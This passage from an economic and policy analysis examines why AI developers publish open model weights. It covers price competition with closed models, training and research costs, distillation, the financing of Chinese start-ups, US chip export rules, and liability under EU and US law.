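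Publicity also has diminishing returns. Moonshot was turning customers away in July, so more publicity could not raise its own sales until it had more chips. It could still help with the Hong Kong stock market listing that Moonshot is reportedly preparing. Publicity can also be unwelcome. DeepSeek suspended its second funding round days after remarks attributed to Liang went viral, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026).

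When a company launches a model before publishing its weights, forecasters can compare the publicity each event brings. If sign-ups and press coverage jump at launch and barely move when the weights appear, publishing the weights adds little publicity. Similarly, if investors come to value open developers at a much lower multiple of revenue than closed ones, they have stopped paying for the attention that open releases attract.

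### How a free model caps a rival's price

Suppose a customer values a finished task at $3.00 when a closed model does it and at $2.60 when a slightly worse open-weight model does it. With no alternative, the closed developer can charge up to $3.00. Then hosts begin to sell the open-weight model at $0.94 per task, which leaves the customer $1.66 better off. The closed developer now has to leave the customer at least as well off, so it can charge at most $1.34. In general,

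highest closed price = open price + difference in value to the customer.

If the open-weight model becomes just as good, the limit falls to $0.94. Competition among hosts keeps the open-weight model's price near the cost of computing, plus any reseller fee.

A cheap closed model would limit a rival's price in the same way, provided its developer could serve every customer. Publishing the weights lets other hosts supply the model when the developer is short of chips. It also makes the limit permanent, because the developer can't withdraw the model once the rival has cut its price.

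In July 2026, prices differed widely per token but much less per task. The per-task figures are average costs on tests by Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 | Open | $0.87 | – |
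| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | – | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | – | $0.55 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | – | $0.31 |

Kimi K3's tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it used so many more that a task cost only about 10% less, on the figures Willison quotes. The two cheapest models per task were both closed, according to figures in *Kimi*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC. Closed developers already hold down one another's prices, so an open-weight release adds less pressure than the token prices suggest. Kimi K3 is also an imperfect substitute for the best closed models. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind the closed frontier at launch, and probably six.

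A shortage of chips weakens the limit further. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* illustrates this with three suppliers that can each make 10 units of the same product, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. If buyers want 25 units at $20, all three suppliers charge about $20, because buyers need some of the most expensive supplier's output. The cheapest supplier makes a profit of $10 a unit and the most expensive makes none. Likewise, while demand for AI exceeds the supply of chips, scarcity keeps prices high regardless of who owns the weights. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August 2026, which Mozilla records as the first such rise for an open model. The limit should tighten as more chips become available.

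Releasing weights to undercut a rival helps a company only if the company gains some of what the rival loses. It can do so if it sells complementary products or would otherwise have to buy the rival's model. Stratechery applies this logic to China as a whole, whose lead in robotics and manufacturing becomes more valuable when AI is cheap. But a start-up like Moonshot, which makes no robots, bears the lost sales alone when it undercuts OpenAI and shares the benefit with every other competitor of OpenAI, so it has little reason to publish weights for this purpose unless its government rewards it.

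DeepSeek's early price cuts fit that view. In May 2024 it charged one yuan per million tokens for its V2 model, about a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's price, and ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba cut their prices. Liang said that DeepSeek had not meant to start a price war and that its price covered costs and left a small profit. The savings came from a more efficient design, so DeepSeek could have made the same cuts with a closed model.

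### The market shock of January 2025

Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in one trading day in January 2025, which *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) attributes to DeepSeek. This is the most dramatic evidence for undercutting, but there are good reasons to doubt that open weights destroy the AI industry's profits.

Nvidia sells chips, and a cheaper model should raise demand for them, as the earlier example of complementary products showed. Investors more likely feared that DeepSeek had found a way to train and run good models on far fewer chips. A closed model that needed as few chips could have caused the same alarm. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose prices an open-weight model would threaten most directly, were not publicly traded at the time, so they had no daily share prices that could reflect the effect on them.

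The timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall in Nvidia's share price to open weights. DeepSeek's low prices and open weights had been public since May 2024, and it had published R1, the model behind the shock, a week before the fall. Investors may have been slow to notice, but one day's trading in one share isn't enough to separate the effect of open weights from that of efficiency, Chinese competition or nervousness about high share prices. Even if open weights did cause the fall, DeepSeek earned nothing from it, so it isn't evidence of a commercial incentive to release them.

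### Whether open weights reduce investment

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, argued on 17 July 2026 that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI development. His argument builds on a point from his June essay, which Willison quotes, that a closed developer earns its margins in the few months before competitors catch up. If an open-weight model quickly matches each new closed model, the developer earns less in those months, and investors have less reason to pay for the next round of chips and data centres. Eventually, perhaps only governments would fund frontier models.

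For example, a hypothetical model that cost $3 billion to train and earned $1 billion a month while it was ahead would make $3 billion in profit if its lead lasted six months. If the lead lasted only two months, the model would lose $1 billion, and a company that foresaw this wouldn't train it.

Ball distinguishes developing AI from adopting it, and concedes that open models spread AI about as fast as closed ones. According to Chizhik's *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (2026), Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that putting AI to use is itself a form of acceleration. Interconnects accepts Ball's economic argument and adds that lower expected profits also make it harder for closed developers to raise money. But it says the result is good for society and predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will remain among the world's most valuable companies.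 Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published a week after Ball's post, says that open-source software gave later engineers a shared foundation to build on.

These replies mostly concern whether slower investment would matter, while Stratechery disputes the reasoning for why investment would slow. It expects sales of inference to grow much faster than training costs, so closed developers can charge less per token and still pay for the next model because they sell far more tokens. In the example above, a company that keeps selling profitably after rivals catch up doesn't have to recover all $3 billion during its lead.

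Investment has not collapsed. Wing VC puts spending on data centres and other capital equipment in 2026 at about $725 billion, in a year of strong open-weight releases. That doesn't refute Ball, since spending might have been higher without those releases. Ball's employer sells closed models, which is a reason to treat the conclusion with caution but doesn't rebut the argument. Open-weight releases plausibly reduce investment, but nobody has shown that the effect is large.

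If Ball is right, undercutting closed rivals could eventually weaken the incentive to release weights. Open developers save money by following methods that closed ones have already proved, and Interconnects notes that catching up is cheaper than inventing. With less investment at the frontier, open developers would have fewer proven methods to follow. One of them might also gain a long lead, which would give it a reason to close its next model.

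### When undercutting stops paying

A company that lowers the market price of models also lowers the price of its own models. Suppose a release cuts prices by $5 per million tokens, and the lower prices bring the company $100 million a year through its other businesses.

| Tokens the releaser sells in a year | Income lost to the lower price | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | $10 million | +$90 million |
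| 20 trillion | $100 million | 0 |
| 60 trillion | $300 million | −$200 million |

The profit inequality already includes this loss as part of lost sales. The loss grows with the company's own sales, but the gain from weakening a rival does not necessarily grow with them.

Ties between companies can have the same effect. According to Stratechery, Meta has sold computing capacity to Anthropic, so Meta could lose a customer if one of its releases cut into Anthropic's revenue.

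DeepSeek is moving down the table. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek might earn a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* infers that this money would come from selling access, because DeepSeek's licence lets companies run the models themselves for free. In early 2025 DeepSeek calculated that R1 could bring in $562,027 a day at a profit of 545% over computing costs, which implies daily costs of about $87,000. A company with margins that high stands to lose profit in a price war.

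In the unconfirmed recording, Liang said that model companies could not possibly keep most of the profit from AI, because too many of them can catch up. A founder who believes this expects little income from keeping a model closed, and will probably continue to release its weights for longer than a founder who expects to dominate.

Prices offer the best evidence of a change. If closed developers keep their prices the same after a strong open-weight release, the release isn't undercutting them much. If an open developer raises its own prices while its sales of access grow, as DeepSeek did in August, it is starting to gain more from high prices than from low ones. A single rise could also reflect a shortage of chips, so it would be stronger evidence if the higher prices lasted after supply improved.

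## Training costs and who can afford them

A company has already paid to train a model by the time it decides what to do with the weights, but training costs can still end frontier-level releases if developers can't afford to train the next model.

### What a final training run costs

Developers rarely disclose the cost of a training run, so outsiders estimate it from the number of arithmetic operations involved. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

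cost = operations ÷ (*P* × *u* × 3,600) × hourly price of a chip

Here *P* is the number of operations a chip can perform each second at top speed, and *u* is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice. For the Chinese models they study, Denain and Wu mostly assume a *P* of 9.89 × 10¹⁴, a *u* of 15–35% during pre-training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed how Anthropic's models had improved since 2023 and supplied a number for the formula (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to a Chinese account of the disclosure, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) points out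 in *backslashN's Shortform*.

With chips running at 25% of top speed and costing $2.25 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $250 million. Other assumptions give costs from $120 million to $560 million. Anthropic's newer chips probably cost less per operation, but post-training uses chips less efficiently, which raises the cost. Many Claude models used well under 10²⁶ operations, but according to a reply to backslashN, the word "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models, such as Fable, used more.

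A final training run near the frontier probably costs between several tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars. In early 2025, Anthropic put the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars (Willison, 2025).

### Research costs more than the final run

Before the final training run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development. They took the totals for Z.ai and MiniMax, a Chinese developer of language and video models, from documents the companies published before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026.

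| Company | Period of spending | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The total was between four and ten times the cost of the final runs. The shares are rough estimates, and MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

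Cheap final runs therefore don't make the frontier cheap to reach. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

By this formula, a company with as many good researchers as its rival but a tenth of the computing power would progress at about 35% of the rival's speed. The exponents are assumed rather than measured, but the formula shows why a shortage of chips also slows the search for better methods.

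Staff add to the cost. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies pay their staff less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

These budgets have since grown quickly at the frontier. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, including inference for customers, in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

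Nobody outside Moonshot or DeepSeek knows what either company spends on research. In early 2025, Z.ai was spending about $370 million a year on research computing. MiniMax was spending between $140 million and $190 million a year. That figure is a range because Epoch AI gives almost the same total for nine months in one analysis and for twelve months in another. If Z.ai and MiniMax tripled their spending in 2026, as OpenAI planned to, each would now spend between $0.4 billion and $1.1 billion a year. This is a guess, but it is a better guide to the cost of staying near the frontier than the cost of one training run.

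### Cheaper methods and a moving target

Better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests and models on a single scale to compare models of different ages. They estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a model that took six units of computing to train last year would take about one now. An older forecast from the American think tank CNAS, which also counted cheaper hardware, projected that the cost of a fixed level of ability would fall a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year.

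A small experiment found much slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year. But the largest model used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and some methods save more compute at larger scales. The experiment also left out post-training, which has recently produced large gains. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 and its later model o3 scores 149, although the two were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training.

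A factor of six is therefore plausible for the whole process, though far from certain. Patel and Han's result is encouraging for open developers in one respect, because anyone could download the methods and data that produced those gains.

Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier as it advances without using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run, because algorithms now account for most of the improvement. Kaplan also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, artificial data and post-training. If that is right, the final training run could stay affordable while the research behind it becomes more expensive every year.

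To see how the two trends combine, suppose a new frontier model costs $1 billion in 2026, including research, and that this cost triples each year, while the cost of matching any given ability falls sixfold a year.

| What a company wants to build | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new frontier model | $1,000m | $3,000m | $9,000m |
| A model six months behind the frontier | $236m | $707m | $2,121m |
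| A model as good as the 2026 frontier | $1,000m | $167m | $28m |

The follower is copying a model from six months earlier, when the frontier bill was lower by a factor of √3, or 1.7. Half a year of better methods has since cut the cost of that ability by √6, or 2.4. In general, if the frontier bill is *B*, grows by a factor *g* each year, and the cost of a fixed ability falls by a factor *e* each year, a company that stays *d* years behind pays

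*B* ÷ (*g* × *e*)^*d*.

The follower pays about a quarter of what the leader pays for training, but its costs still triple every year, and it never gets any closer to the leader. A company that only wants to match the capabilities of 2026 models pays less over time. Good open-weight models could therefore remain plentiful long after the last start-up has stopped trying to build frontier-level ones.

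The follower's saving depends on learning the new methods. If it learned none of those discovered in the past six months, it would pay $577 million in 2026 instead of $236 million. If it stayed three months behind and learned all the new methods, it would pay $485 million. The example also assumes that research gets cheaper as fast as training does, which probably understates the follower's costs.

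### What distillation saves

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A follower sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The follower then needs less human-written material and less trial and error.

DeepSeek tested this by training smaller Qwen models from Alibaba on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

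| Model | Active weights | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of the skill at mathematics but lost most of the skill at science, where guessing alone would score 25%. How cheaply distillation seems to reproduce a model's skill can therefore depend on the test.

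Across a broad range of tasks, the saving is smaller. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat other open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of that recipe, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut a follower's computing several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Even if distillation cut the computing needed to match Anthropic to a third, the two companies' combined spending would cover less than a third of what remained.

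Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges. Those exchanges may have contained 100 billion tokens, and about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. RedMonk calls the American accusations against Chinese developers unsubstantiated. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, says distillation helps Chinese companies but is "not a panacea", and he expects that new restrictions on it would not determine whether those companies keep up.

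The spending figures mostly support Lambert. If copying could replace research, followers would use most of their computing for final training runs. MiniMax devotes a larger share to those runs than OpenAI does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and both Chinese companies use most of their research computing for other things. A follower also has to do much of its own post-training, in which a model attempts tasks and software reinforces the approaches that worked.

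Competitors can distill only models they can query. Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model it sells. If closed developers kept such models to themselves for longer, followers would have to pay for more of their own research.

### Who can pay

MiniMax and Z.ai give the clearest view of a start-up's finances because they had to publish accounts before going public. Epoch AI compares them with Anthropic, whose figures come from press reports of its own projections.

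| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Computing for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and everything else | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Expenses per dollar of revenue | $2.16 | $5.92 | $11.56 |

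All three spent more than they earned, but the two Chinese companies were much further from covering their costs. MiniMax kept 23.3% of its revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, according to China Innovation Watch. At that margin, it would have needed about $610 million of revenue to pay for its research computing, but it had only $53 million. Z.ai's revenue grew more than fivefold between 2022 and 2024, to 312 million yuan, but it spent 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024.

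The leaders' revenue has since grown much faster than their followers could match. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much as those two, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and their sources of income include cloud computing and advertising, which Moonshot and DeepSeek don't have. Open developers can't count on the leaders running out of money either. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson argues from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier computing.

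Start-ups therefore depend on investors' money. If Moonshot spent at Z.ai's 2025 rate of about $620 million a year, the $2 billion it raised in May 2026 would by itself last a little over three years. At three times that rate, it would last about 13 months, and DeepSeek's $7.4 billion about four years.

China also subsidises AI companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, through vehicles such as an $8 billion national AI investment fund, according to RedMonk. Such subsidies could keep a start-up going for a while, but the whole fund is smaller than Anthropic's spending on computing in a single quarter.

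Amazon, Meta and Nvidia face no comparable limit. A research programme costing $1 billion a year would equal about half a day of the roughly $725 billion in capital spending that Wing VC counts for 2026. Nvidia receives much of that money by selling chips. It paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, about 60 times Z.ai's yearly spending on research computing.

Even these companies have begun to feel some financial strain. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. A company that has to borrow for data centres may think harder about whether to give a model away. Still, if Amazon or Meta stopped releasing weights to save money, it would do so by choice, whereas a start-up might have to stop.

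### The American rule on overseas data centres

Money helps a developer only if the developer can spend it on computing power. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, according to its prospectus, cited in ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Z.ai also relies mainly on outside suppliers. American export controls stop Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's best chips, but these companies could still rent the chips in data centres abroad.

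The United States restricted that route on 19 November 2026. Data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for advanced AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). If Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

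Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published it. If Moonshot had to wait a year to replace it, the lag would reach 429 days before the next model arrived. That model might also miss the six-month limit, because closed developers would have had an extra half-year to pull ahead. Moonshot would then have dropped out of the frontier-level group without deciding to withhold its weights.

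It is harder to predict how having fewer chips would affect Moonshot's incentives. The company would depend more on fees from outside hosts, which favours publishing the weights. But each model would also have to earn enough to cover a longer wait for the next one, so Moonshot might sell access for some months before releasing the weights.

Chinese chips may eventually fill the gap. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a 1.6-trillion-weight model entirely on Chinese-made chips (Fortune, 2026). *Keeping up with the GPTs*, written in April, predicted that export controls and slow growth in Chinese chip production would keep the American lead from narrowing much for two or three years. The new rule makes that more likely.

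### Lambert's prediction of funding trouble

In May 2026, Lambert predicted that Chinese open-weight companies would be the first to struggle to raise money, possibly before the end of the year, and that the effect on their models would appear three to nine months later. Lambert argued that "only real AI revenue begets more investment", and that these companies have little revenue.

Judging by public evidence, this had not happened by early December. Moonshot and DeepSeek raised large sums in the same month as the prediction, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. DeepSeek's funding round was reportedly suspended because of unwelcome publicity, not a lack of interested investors. The new reseller fees and DeepSeek's price rise could reflect a growing need for income, but they don't prove it.

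Lambert gave the end of 2026 as the earliest date, so the prediction could still come true. If funding trouble began in December, weaker models would follow between March and September 2027. Forecasters should have better evidence by the end of March 2027, the deadline under Hong Kong's rules for Z.ai and MiniMax to publish their 2026 results. If research spending at both companies has grown much faster than revenue since the 2025 accounts, they will need new investors soon, and Moonshot probably will too.

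## Law, liability and dangerous capabilities

Law can make releasing weights more or less profitable. Lighter rules and government support for open developers add to *G*, the other gains from openness, while *D*, the expected liability for harm, counts against release. Governments can also forbid even a profitable release. Because the legal benefits go mostly to weaker models and the penalties mostly to stronger ones, the legal incentive to publish weights weakens as models improve.

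### Lighter duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives open-source developers an explicit legal advantage. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, apply to any company that makes one available in the EU, including by download. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text.

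A developer that uses a free and open-source licence is exempt from three duties, unless its model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers on the scale of the whole EU market. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* describes each duty. The table also covers a licence with reseller fees.

| Duty | Open-source licence, no systemic risk | Licence with reseller fees, no systemic risk | Any licence, systemic risk |
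|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

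Reseller fees disqualify a licence because the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these rules require that anyone can use the model without paying. Terms that fail include separate licences for particular commercial uses and payment for use above a certain scale. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have terms of this kind. Amazon's acceptable-use policy for Ergo is less clear-cut because the Commission allows proportionate restrictions aimed at safety. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the law.

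The licence hardly affects how the AI Act treats a frontier-level release, because the Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. By the earlier cost estimate, that much training costs about $25 million, so a model near the frontier very probably exceeds the threshold. The threshold dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. Moonshot therefore loses no exemption under the AI Act by charging reseller fees for Kimi K3, because so large a model would not have been exempt even under a free licence.

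A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. An open-weight developer six months behind the frontier has a reasonable argument. If DeepSeek succeeded with it, the company could then qualify for the exemption through its free licence. Moonshot would find the argument harder to make for a model that trailed the best closed one by 64 days.

These rules still stood in December 2026. The EU amended the Act in July, but the law firm CMS (2026) describes the obligations for general-purpose models as generally unchanged, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still lists the open-source exemption. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by testing models, restricting them and fining their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models,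 block market access*). For a company with Moonshot's revenue of a little over $200 million, 3% would be about $6 million, so the maximum fine would be €15 million.

The Commission's strongest power is hard to apply to open weights. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could comply with such an order by switching a model off, but Moonshot can't recall downloaded copies of Kimi, so a regulator has a reason to act before release.

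So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In August it sent requests for information to more than 30 developers, without naming them all, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of safety incidents.

### How a legal definition changes what companies release

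In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study when an exemption like the EU's would lead a developer to open its model. They assume that a regulator sets a required level of openness between 0 and 1, and that a developer below that level pays a penalty, which represents the cost of the duties that exempt developers avoid. The developer chooses how open to be, and another company then adapts the model and shares the revenue. More openness makes adaptation cheaper and lowers the developer's hosting costs, but it also reduces what the developer can charge.

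The developer meets the standard if the penalty is at least

*θ* × [(*δ* − *ε* − *c*) × *α*₁ + *α*₀].

Here *θ* is the openness required and *δ* is the developer's share of revenue if the model is closed. *ε* is the reputation the developer gains from openness and *c* is the cost of running the model, both per unit of performance. *α*₀ and *α*₁ are the model's performance before and after the other company adapts it, and performance equals revenue in this theory.

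For example, suppose a closed model would bring in $100 million, all of it for the developer, and adaptation would add little. With *ε* = 0.15 and *c* = 0.01, which Qiu and colleagues use in one of their illustrations, the formulas give these results.

| Openness required | Smallest penalty that makes the developer comply | Profit if it complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $55 million | $44 million |
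| 0.5 | $92 million | $7 million |
| 0.7 | None would work | −$30 million |

At 0.7, the developer stays closed and pays a moderate penalty, or leaves the market if the penalty is severe. A definition that is too strict therefore produces no extra openness. The necessary penalty also rises in proportion to the model's revenue.

The figures are probably too high, because the theory assumes that preparing a fully open release costs as much as the original model earns. If preparation were free, a required openness of 0.5 would still need a penalty of $42 million. The AI Act's exemption saves a developer two sets of documents and a representative's fee, which can't be worth nearly that much. The exemption may persuade a developer to release a small model that would earn little anyway, but it doesn't cover strong models.

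Qiu and colleagues also find that without regulation, developers prefer to close their stronger models, which agrees with Habibi's regressions. But their theory has only one developer, and they leave competition to later work, so it can't explain why Moonshot published Kimi K3 when rivals were close behind it.

### Government favour in the United States

The United States supports open weights through policy statements, contracts and regulatory restraint, but has no exemption comparable to the EU's. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models and proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics. Several government agencies have also bought from Reflection, an open-weight developer.

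In the industry letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft and the other signatories tried to extend this support. They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also asked policymakers not to treat distillation in general as theft, but accepted targeted action against unlawful copying. They conceded that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace.

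The letter is weak evidence that its signatories intend to publish model weights. OpenAI and Google signed it while keeping their best models closed. Nvidia, AMD and many of the companies that host open-weight models also signed, and they profit no matter who pays to train the models. The letter is better evidence of political support for open weights. A government that wanted a general ban would now have to overrule most of the American technology industry, which makes a ban less likely.

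Support of this kind can raise *G* somewhat, especially for an American start-up that hopes for government contracts. But American officials favour open American models largely because the best alternatives are Chinese, so they would have less reason to support American releases if Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped releasing their weights.

### Who pays when a downloaded model causes harm

Suppose someone downloads a model, strips out its safeguards and uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The attacker is liable but may be impossible to find. The hospital could instead sue the company that hosted the model, the person who published the stripped version, or the original developer.

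To win a negligence case against the developer, the hospital generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, that the failure caused the damage, and that the damage was foreseeable. Moonshot disclaims all liability in its licence for Kimi K3, but that wouldn't settle the matter because the hospital never agreed to the licence.

Causation is probably the developer's best defence. The developer can argue that a criminal deliberately caused the damage after the release, and that the criminal could have used another model. The second argument works only if an equally capable open-weight model already existed. A company with a long lead can't use that argument, so its expected liability rises with its lead, as do the sales it loses by releasing the weights.

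There is no settled standard of reasonable care for companies that publish model weights. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that legislators, agencies and courts interpret the standard very differently, and that they put open developers at an unfair disadvantage by relying on customs that come mainly from closed developers, who can monitor users and revoke their access. A court could accept the same facts and conclude that it is careless to publish a dangerous model knowing that nobody can monitor its use. Courts have held developers liable for software that helps people pirate music or films, but unlike a general-purpose model, that software had an unlawful purpose from the start.

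Legislators may decide before the market does whether companies keep releasing frontier model weights. Several American states, including California and New York, have considered making developers of frontier models liable when others misuse them, often with exceptions for models that are cheap to train. AI Frontiers calls this a "regulatory cliff", because a developer's liability jumps when its model passes the cost threshold. At the end of September 2026, a bipartisan group of US senators called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

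### Product liability in the EU from 9 December 2026

Under product liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends this rule to software, including AI, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the older rules, which left the status of software unclear, probably apply to both models but won't apply to their successors.

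The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion protects a volunteer or a university, but it is unlikely to protect a company that collects reseller fees, and it may not protect one that gives its weights away to attract customers for hosting or chips. A company's claim to the exclusion therefore weakens as its commercial reason for publishing grows stronger. The directive also expressly treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, which counts against the argument that a file of weights is mere information, which the directive does not treat as a product.

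Several features limit what a developer could owe:

- Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to personal property and data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that lost money by itself doesn't count. The hospital could not use the directive to recover its costs, though a patient injured because of the attack might.
- A company that sells a product under its own brand is liable for defects in the model inside it. If the model came from a non-commercial project, the seller is liable and the project isn't. If a commercial developer supplied the model, the victim can sue both.
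- Anyone who substantially changes a product outside the original maker's control takes on a manufacturer's liability when they supply it to others. This could shift the blame to whoever strips out the safeguards.

The duty to supply security updates is hard to apply to open weights. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that a maker can be liable for failing to supply these updates for as long as it controls the software. Moonshot can publish corrected weights but can't install them on anyone's machine. If courts decide that it has lost control for this reason, open developers will face a lighter duty than closed ones. If they decide that being able to publish a correction counts as control, Moonshot could be liable for flaws it discovers after release, in copies it can't update.

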